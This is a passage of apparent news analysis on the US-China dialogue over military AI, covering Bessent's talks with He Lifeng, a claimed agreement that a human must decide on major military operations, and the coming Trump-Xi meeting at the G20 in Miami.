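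So far, the public record of the dialogue consists of one exchange between Bessent and He in New York and whatever passed between the two delegations in Shenzhen. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November session or said that the channel is open. They may have made more progress in private, and a channel, unlike a declaration, doesn't have to be public to work. But its staff need to know that it exists and what it is for. On the day he described the military agreement, Bessent also complained that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Nobody outside the talks can say whether such an attack is an incident that Beijing should report to Washington, or Washington to Beijing.

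Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle there, which may leave little time for AI. But the standing of Bessent's claim would change if Xinhua published just one sentence saying "the two sides agreed" that a person must decide on any major military operation.
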